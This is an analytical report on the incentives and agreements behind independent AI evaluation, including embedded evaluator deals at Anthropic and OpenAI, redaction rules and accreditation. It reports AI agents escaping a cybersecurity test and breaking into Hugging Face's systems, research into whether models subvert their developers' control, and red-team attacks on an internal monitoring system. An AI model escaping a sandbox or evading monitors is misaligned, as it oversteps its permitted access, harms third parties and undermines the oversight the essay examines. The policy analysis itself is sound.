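After the common baseline, each institute changed different settings, such as how much text the model could produce or which tools it had. Most of these changes made little difference. The choice of benchmark mattered much more, which suggests that another institute would have learned more from a new benchmark than from new settings.

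Ten institutes took part in at least one of the exercises, but the number that independently searched for flaws may be smaller. Adan and colleagues found that the lead institutes ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results in every exercise. Canada and Kenya have no documented role in running a model in any of them. Institutes that judge the same answers can correct one another's judgements, but they can't find flaws that the original prompts didn't reveal.

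Kenya wrote ten of the 158 tasks in the fraud and privacy test. The rest came from existing public collections and were often adapted for agents. Developers and other evaluators can use those collections too, so the institutes may have found many failures that others would have found anyway. Each of the ten new tasks may have added more than a reused one, because they covered risks such as phishing and impersonation from the viewpoint of a country that rarely designs such tests.

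These exercises were meant to improve testing methods, and the published results are of limited use to anyone choosing a model. Vij and colleagues name the two models they tested, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, but don't say which results belong to which model. Seah and colleagues don't name theirs. The developers may have received more detail privately, but the published results alone added little to public coverage.

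### A simulation of how developers respond to benchmarks

The tests evaluators choose can also affect what developers build. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated this with six AI developers, one evaluator, a regulator, funders, the media and 51 groups of customers. Language models made decisions for the developers, funders and regulator in some runs, and simple rules did so in others.

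Each simulated developer has a level of ability in six areas: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and work as an agent. A benchmark score is a weighted average of these abilities, plus random error. Customer satisfaction is also a weighted average of them, with weights based on what customers need. When the two sets of weights differ, a developer can raise its score without raising customer satisfaction as much.

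Dave and colleagues compared public benchmarks with private ones. Private benchmarks brought scores closer to customer satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks but further from it on the other three, in all ten runs with language models.

This happens because the private version of a benchmark gives the six abilities slightly different weights. If a developer has ability c_d in area d, and the public and private weights are w_d and v_d, its score changes by

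Σ_d c_d(v_d − w_d)

To take an invented example, a medical benchmark might give knowledge a weight of 0.65 and reasoning 0.35. A developer with 0.6 in knowledge and 0.8 in reasoning then scores 0.67. If the private version moves 0.1 of the weight from knowledge to reasoning, the score rises to 0.69, although the model is no better for its users. If the original score already overstated customer satisfaction, the private benchmark overstates it more.

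The main result depends on several of Dave and colleagues' choices. When they gave the private benchmarks the same weights as the public ones, the consistent pattern disappeared. When they started with a different set of benchmarks, two of the three that had moved further from satisfaction did not do so in any of the rule-based runs. When they measured satisfaction only among the customers who care most about safety, the change reversed for four of the 13 benchmarks. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, and these results support that modest description.

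The simulation also provides little evidence on the earlier argument that private tests lead developers to improve a wider range of skills. In its rule-based runs, 93% to 96% of the effect came directly from scoring the same models with different weights, and developers' skills hardly changed. Dave and colleagues didn't instruct the simulated developers to work out and target the private weights, and real companies might try harder to do so.

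Because the simulation has only one evaluator, which doesn't choose how much effort to spend, it can't show whether one evaluator crowds out another or what happens when access becomes cheaper.

### Whether cheaper access leads to more testing

Some of the best descriptions of subsidised testing come from Africa, where Adan and colleagues studied 12 projects. Several relied on *credits*, which allow free use of a company's models or computers up to a limit. The Uhura benchmark team used credits from OpenAI to test models in African languages. AfroBench covered 64 African languages with credits from two providers. Lelapa AI, a South African company, used free computing from Microsoft to train and test its own model.

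AfroBench probably could not have covered so many languages without some help with the cost. But SAfriSenti used its university's hardware and some paid cloud services, with no outside funding, so not every group needs a subsidy to begin. Adan and colleagues studied only projects with enough published documentation, so their sample would miss groups that never obtained access, or that received credits and produced nothing.

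Credits often ran out when a project ended. The IrokoBench team combined five short-term sources of support and had to apply for each separately. None of the five projects that built or ran capability benchmarks documented computing access beyond its current work, and none of the 12 projects documented access to a company's model before release. A team without continued access may find flaws in today's model but be unable to check whether the next one still has them.

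Free credits also leave the provider in control. Adan and colleagues judged only two projects, SAfriSenti and the Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI, to be highly independent, and both controlled their computing resources. They rated projects that designed their own tests but relied on other people's infrastructure at most partly independent. This is partly by definition, since Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Still, a group that will need new credits has reason to worry about offending the company that provides them.

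More computing doesn't always reveal more capability. In the joint cybersecurity tests, one model reached its limit of 2.5 million tokens on 81% of its failed attempts at the harder benchmark, but doubling the limit hardly improved its success rate. Both models had reached diminishing returns before one million tokens. Stronger models may make better use of long runs, so this result may not apply to the latest frontier systems.

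These cases don't show how much cheaper access increases testing. That would require comparing the same or very similar evaluators before and after they received credits, paid a lower price or gained access to open weights. Neither the work by Adan and colleagues nor the two large collections include such a comparison, though such evidence may exist elsewhere. Reuel and colleagues recorded which models had open weights, but open and closed models also differ in popularity, age and ability.

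A developer could produce better evidence by offering credits to a random half of the qualified groups that applied, then counting the distinct flaws each half found. It would also need to record how much both halves tested other companies' models. Otherwise, it might mistake testing diverted from those models for an increase in testing overall. A similar shift occurred on HackerOne, where new programmes gained reports while existing ones lost some.

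## Access and publication agreements at frontier developers

Free credits let outsiders run more tests, but they need a company's agreement to see how it trains and monitors its models. The agreement sets what the evaluator can look at, how long it has access and what it can publish. Anthropic and OpenAI each made several such agreements in late 2026, on different terms.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

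On 15 October, Anthropic said it was bringing METR's staff inside instead of publishing more itself because some of the evidence about its models could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Outsiders could examine this evidence and then publish their conclusions about the risks.

Reuters reported that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, added that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

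METR is the only evaluator so far in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | Needs no approval, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| 3 | Close to that of an employee | Similar to tier 2 |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and publication rights afterwards.

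Anthropic understandably starts new evaluators in the first tier, since it can't yet know how well they protect confidential information. But an evaluator that hopes for promotion may hesitate to publish a harsh first review. Anthropic could reduce this problem by basing promotion on how evaluators handle confidential information, regardless of what they conclude about the model.

The approval rule can also reduce how hard evaluators search. With the quadratic search costs of the earlier models and k = 2, an evaluator that cares only about publishing its findings searches until it finds 50% of the flaws if it can publish everything. If it expects Anthropic to approve only 60% of its findings, it stops at 30% and publishes 18% of the total. An evaluator that only wants Anthropic to repair the flaws would search equally hard under either rule, because Anthropic learns of every finding.

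In the upper tiers, Anthropic can't veto findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question them without revealing what Anthropic removed.

This right to object makes redaction more damaging to the developer. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a safeguard is faulty, and the evaluator has a 50% chance of obtaining evidence that settles the question. The developer redacts that evidence 60% of the time if the safeguard is faulty and 20% of the time if it isn't. If readers know only that the report contains no such evidence, they should think a fault is 36% likely. If they also know that the developer redacted it, they should think a fault is 56% likely.

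Readers still won't know what the evidence was, which was also the problem with Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment of its AI-driven research.

A right to dispute redactions also doesn't cover evidence that the developer never put in a report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concerns the February 2026 risk report. For the review, METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic hadn't asked METR to comment on any specific redactions, but the risk report still relied heavily on evidence outsiders couldn't see, including internal tests of AI research ability. METR tried to mark where such evidence had affected its conclusions.

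### The dispute over who controls publication

The October terms followed a disagreement over control of publication. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* quoted two unnamed people as saying that, on 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. According to one of them, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

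Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It did reserve the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said that it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

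A contract that Reuters saw gives some support to the unnamed sources, because it can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies routinely impose such terms on firms they work with, so the clause is not in itself evidence that a developer wants to hide bad results. But an evaluator may need information that the developer regards as a trade secret to explain a risk.

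The companies also worried that embedded evaluators might take secrets to rivals. One proposed safeguard was to have the developer's employees watch the evaluators work, but this could discourage other employees from speaking frankly to the evaluators. Another was to stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. METR has since made agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any such rule must apply to individual staff rather than whole organisations. Even a rule for individuals would make it harder for an evaluator who finds a weakness at one company to check for it at another.

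A developer can influence an evaluator's report even if it can't veto it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted that Anthropic had the chance to review and edit the summary METR wrote of its own tests of Claude Opus 5.5, though METR approved the final text.

METR and Redwood Research also changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. The report covered a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Reuters, METR and Redwood stood by their findings and said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents had affected their judgement calls in writing and redacting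 the report.

The fear of retaliation is a disclosure cost like those in the earlier models, and it affects evaluators who take no payment for their work. They were also worried about other developers, so a promise from OpenAI not to retaliate would have removed only part of this cost.

### What OpenAI agreed in November

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo's agreement is the easiest to compare with METR's at Anthropic, because both involve six people:

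| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, for agreed models, periods and questions |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI chooses which staff can speak |
| Information withheld | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for security, intellectual property or technical reasons |
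| Publication | No veto, but narrow redactions | Two reports, with redactions that may include supporting evidence |
| Objections | METR can question redactions publicly | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan evadir controles* (2026) reported that OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because it was unfavourable. The promise is useful but may be hard to enforce, since unfavourable data can also be confidential. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) called Apollo's right to describe the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and treated it as an essential part of the agreement.

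The rules on conversations are stricter. As thezvi quoted the terms, Apollo can't publish information from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned a monitor that failed last month, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the failure or spend some of its four months looking for evidence of it. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so. This protects readers from false rumours, but it makes the most useful conversations harder to act on.

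Employees who aren't on OpenAI's approved list can't freely help either. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. She also objected that none of the four groups could read the company's internal Slack messages. An evaluator who has to rely on approved employees to know where to look will probably find the problems the company already knows how to describe.

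Besides the list, dismissals may also discourage employees. thezvi wrote that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. He thought the dismissals could make others more cautious, whether or not they were justified. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching auditors negotiate over small improvements in access during the week of the dismissal, even though chief executive Sam Altman had already promised access like an employee's.

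In a statement to NPR, whose story WXPR carried, OpenAI replied that standards for embedded evaluation don't exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. The company is also giving outsiders much that they couldn't get from a public model. Its list of internal resources, quoted by ITPro, includes source code, training data and monitoring systems.

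The other three agreements are narrower in different ways:

- **METR** can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but the first phase covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI conceded that this was less than METR had proposed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quoted that proposal, which asked for access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.
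- **Transluce** will work on site for six weeks, as it explained in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. According to thezvi, it can't share results about internal-only models with the public. A second assessment of about eight weeks may follow in early 2027, with information about how test results affect decisions to release a model.
- **Goodfire** will publish some of what it learns, but it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire reportedly refused.

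These assignments overlap slightly, which may be useful. Apollo will ask whether training rewards subversion, while METR will look for misbehaviour in one training run, so each could catch something the other misses. thezvi pointed out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. More time would not close that gap unless OpenAI also changed what the four can examine.

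### How depth, information and time depend on one another

Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators often have limited model access, information and time, and that each of these limits can make an evaluation less rigorous. They criticised the European Union's code of practice because it calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what that means. A developer could satisfy such a vague requirement by offering more access, information or time, whichever is easiest for it to provide.

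Information from the developer is most useful when an evaluator has little time. Suppose an evaluator needs three working days to learn how a model and its test tools work, and documents from the developer cut this to one day. In a five-day visit, the documents double testing time from two days to four. In a 20-day visit, they increase it from 17 days to 19, or by only 12%.

Deeper access increases coverage only if the visit is long enough to make up for the extra setup time. Suppose access to a model's internals makes each day of testing twice as productive, but the evaluator needs ten days to set up the tools, compared with three for ordinary testing. A developer could grant this access for a week and seem impressive without increasing coverage, because the evaluator would still be setting up when the visit ended. The deeper access becomes better than ordinary testing only when the visit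 is longer than 17 days, since 2 × (17 − 10) = 17 − 3.

The Hugging Face investigation is an example of these limits. The three outside researchers originally had two days at OpenAI, then returned twice, for six days in total. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Mother Jones reported that the researchers had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, even though they considered the agents' judgement and reliability significantly worse than a human researcher's. Having the missing transcripts at the start would have helped the researchers more than extra days, but they then needed more days to read the complete set.

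Short visits can still be productive if the question is narrow. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new vulnerabilities. METR had done similar work at Anthropic in March, and the two testers could presumably reuse some of what METR had learned there, leaving more of the three weeks for testing.

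### Whether six people are enough

Global Security Mag printed an objection to Anthropic's agreement from Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who thought six people couldn't audit a frontier AI company. Anthropic had compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but Krell noted that bank examiners work in whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established practice. He expected the METR group to spend most of its capacity reading internal documents and to leave some things unreviewed.

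John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, was much more favourable in the same article, welcoming the agreement as the kind of oversight people had been asking for and hoping it would become standard. The two views are compatible, since six people can find serious problems without being able to show that no others exist.

Krell's objection is also an argument for larger teams. For instance, a team of six might have 120 working days a month and need 80 of them to keep up with internal documents, which leaves 40 for its own tests. A team of twelve would have 160 days left, four times as many, because the reading would still take 80. Two separate teams of six would each have to read the documents, leaving 80 days for tests between them. The second team might notice something in the documents that the first had missed, but the developer would get half as much testing as from a single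 team of twelve.

A small team can also limit its review to part of a report. METR reviewed the sections on misalignment and automated research in Anthropic's August risk report, while SecureBio reviewed the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. METR published its reviews on 20 October and 5 November. Dividing the report this way avoids duplicate work, but it takes time, and a model may already be in use by the time the last review appears.

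### Protection for people who test without an agreement

Most outside testers use public models rather than working inside a developer, and they may break a company's terms of service when they try to make a model misbehave. Longpre and others have proposed that companies offer these researchers both a legal safe harbour and a technical one, which is a promise not to suspend their accounts.

Promises not to sue researchers and not to suspend their accounts affect different stages of testing. A lawsuit is unlikely but could ruin an individual, so fear of one may stop someone from starting. Suspension does much less harm but is more likely to interrupt a researcher who is already finding flaws. A company that promises only not to sue could still end a productive search by closing the researcher's account.

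A safe harbour is more useful with a clear *disclosure policy*, in which a company sets out what people may test, where to report a flaw and when they may publish it. Companies often ask for a delay so that they can fix the flaw first, and software researchers commonly allow 90 days. During that time, other evaluators don't know that anyone has found the flaw, so they may spend weeks finding it again. A longer delay gives the company more time but can increase duplicate findings.

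Longpre and his colleagues have also proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws and a shared centre that would pass each report to every company affected. The centre would matter most for jailbreaks that work on several models. If ten researchers find such flaws and six companies need to know, direct reporting could require 60 separate contacts, whereas each researcher would report only once through the centre.

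Shared reporting systems such as FLARE-AI could also reduce duplicates if evaluators can check them before finishing their work. In the earlier example with 20 flaws, five evaluators made 27.5 findings, of which only 12 were distinct. A shared log could have saved them the work of writing up and checking the other 15.5, but coverage would have risen only if they had used that time to look for harder flaws.

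The log would need enough detail to identify duplicates, but not enough for attackers to learn how to exploit unrepaired flaws. One compromise would be to show registered evaluators the type of flaw and the models affected, but keep the working attack private.

Capture-recapture also needs independent searches, but evaluators who read the log will avoid flaws that others have found. Their findings will then overlap little even if few flaws remain, so the method will overestimate how many are left. Evaluators could solve this by recording their findings privately for an initial period and opening the log afterwards.

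### Many independent testers or a few insiders

Some people would rely mainly on a large number of legally protected testers. The best reason is that developers don't choose them. A doctor who notices a model's dangerous medical advice needs no invitation from the developer and can publish without risking a contract. A large group also has more varied skills than any team of six, so it should miss fewer of the flaws that are hard to find.

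But these testers mostly see the product that customers use, while several recent incidents involved agents that developers were running internally. Tom's Guide reported that OpenAI found its agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the production ChatGPT setup. If such behaviour occurred in one internal run in 100 and one public run in 10,000, an evaluator would need about 300 internal runs or about 30,000 public runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Cheap public access may therefore add very little to the search for this kind of flaw.

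More testers would also send more duplicate and worthless reports, as has happened in bug bounty programmes. Supporters of adding testers could reply that a developer can hire more people to review reports, but it can't buy knowledge of a language or profession that nobody on its staff has.

The best argument for giving a few evaluators deep access is that they can study what happens before release. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, METR argued that testing just before a release is not an adequate way to manage AI risk. Evaluators with deep access can watch training, read incident records and compare what the company does with what it has promised. Keeping the group small also makes it easier for the developer to protect its secrets.

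The main objection is *capture*, in which an evaluator, even an honest one, comes to serve the company it is supposed to examine. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for privileged access, whether or not anyone says so. If a developer can replace evaluators or choose not to invite them back, they have a reason to choose the milder of two defensible conclusions.

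In September 2026, more than 200 researchers signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. According to Tom's Guide, the evaluators behind the letter also wanted embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture would have trouble meeting that condition because it runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will also fund Accenture's evaluation work directly. Anthropic has written that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. Accenture may be too large to depend on one customer, but it could still lose its other business with Anthropic.

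Nonprofits that use their own money avoid part of the problem, but donors can't necessarily pay for a team inside every developer. Having a few evaluators inside developers may also leave others with less testing to do, or less reason to do it. METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that whether it expanded its capacity would depend partly on how well governments and other evaluators performed evaluations. This is roughly what we would expect if evaluators' efforts are strategic substitutes. But METR also listed access, hiring and government requirements as factors, so we can't tell from the statement how much other evaluators' work affects its decision.

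### Accredited verification organisations

Another proposal is for a government, or a body it recognises, to accredit private verification organisations. Developers would have to use an accredited organisation, and the accrediting body could withdraw accreditation from those that did poor work. The most persuasive argument for this proposal is that evaluators would no longer depend on each developer's goodwill for access. A legal requirement would also have eased METR and Redwood's worry about discouraging future invitations, because developers would have to admit someone.

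In the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI promised independent evaluation. The accord is voluntary, and Reuters reported that it did not specify how the reviews should work. Each company can therefore choose its own evaluators and negotiate how much access they get.

Accreditation doesn't prevent developers from looking for the most lenient evaluator. If one accredited evaluator would delay a third of releases and another would delay a tenth, a developer free to choose has an incentive to hire the second. If the accrediting body assigned evaluators instead, the stricter one wouldn't lose business, though the body would need enough expertise to assign them sensibly.

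Evaluators also have few frontier developers to work for. Even if an organisation earned equal fees from all six companies that signed the accord, losing one would cost it a sixth of its income. Paying evaluators from a common fund would stop their income from depending on any one developer's approval.

Standards would make results easier to compare and might reduce time spent negotiating. But if accreditation required every organisation to use the same tests, their evaluations would have the same blind spots. The accrediting body could instead set minimum conditions for access, independence and disclosure, and let evaluators choose at least some of their methods.

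### Assigned subjects and pooled results

Evaluators could also divide the subjects among themselves and pool their findings. METR and SecureBio reviewed different parts of Anthropic's August risk report, which shows how dividing the subjects might work. The benefit is clearest when specialists are scarce, because a biologist can spend the whole visit on biology instead of doing a mediocre cybersecurity test. Evaluators also avoid repeating each other's simple tests.

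When evaluators specialise, only one group may look for a flaw that is hard to find. All the groups can also miss failures that cross subjects, such as a model that behaves safely in a biology test but uses its coding skills to get round a restriction on laboratory software. A developer might therefore assign most subjects to one group each, but pay for a second, independent search where a missed flaw would do the most harm.

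A developer that assigns the subjects evaluators test can leave out an embarrassing one without restricting any evaluator's conclusions. If the evaluators made the list together, they could at least publish which subjects the developer had refused them access to test.

Pooling works best when evaluators share their techniques as well as their findings. Suppose two evaluators work at different developers, and each has a technique that finds 40% of a model's flaws. If they share their techniques, each can use both, which raises coverage at each developer from 40% to 64%, assuming the two techniques work independently.

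Sharing techniques within a single developer may add nothing. If A and B both test the same model, they already reach 64% between them, and running both techniques twice would only produce duplicates unless the second evaluator improved one. Techniques are therefore more valuable to a group at another company than to one at the same company, but sharing between companies is the hardest kind to arrange because developers fear leaks.

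Rival evaluators have their own reasons not to pool their testing techniques. A firm that sells testing may have spent months developing an attack that wins it contracts, and a nonprofit may need original findings to attract donors. Both may invest less in new techniques if they must share them immediately. The pool could let an evaluator keep a new technique private for one round of tests and require it to share the technique before the next.
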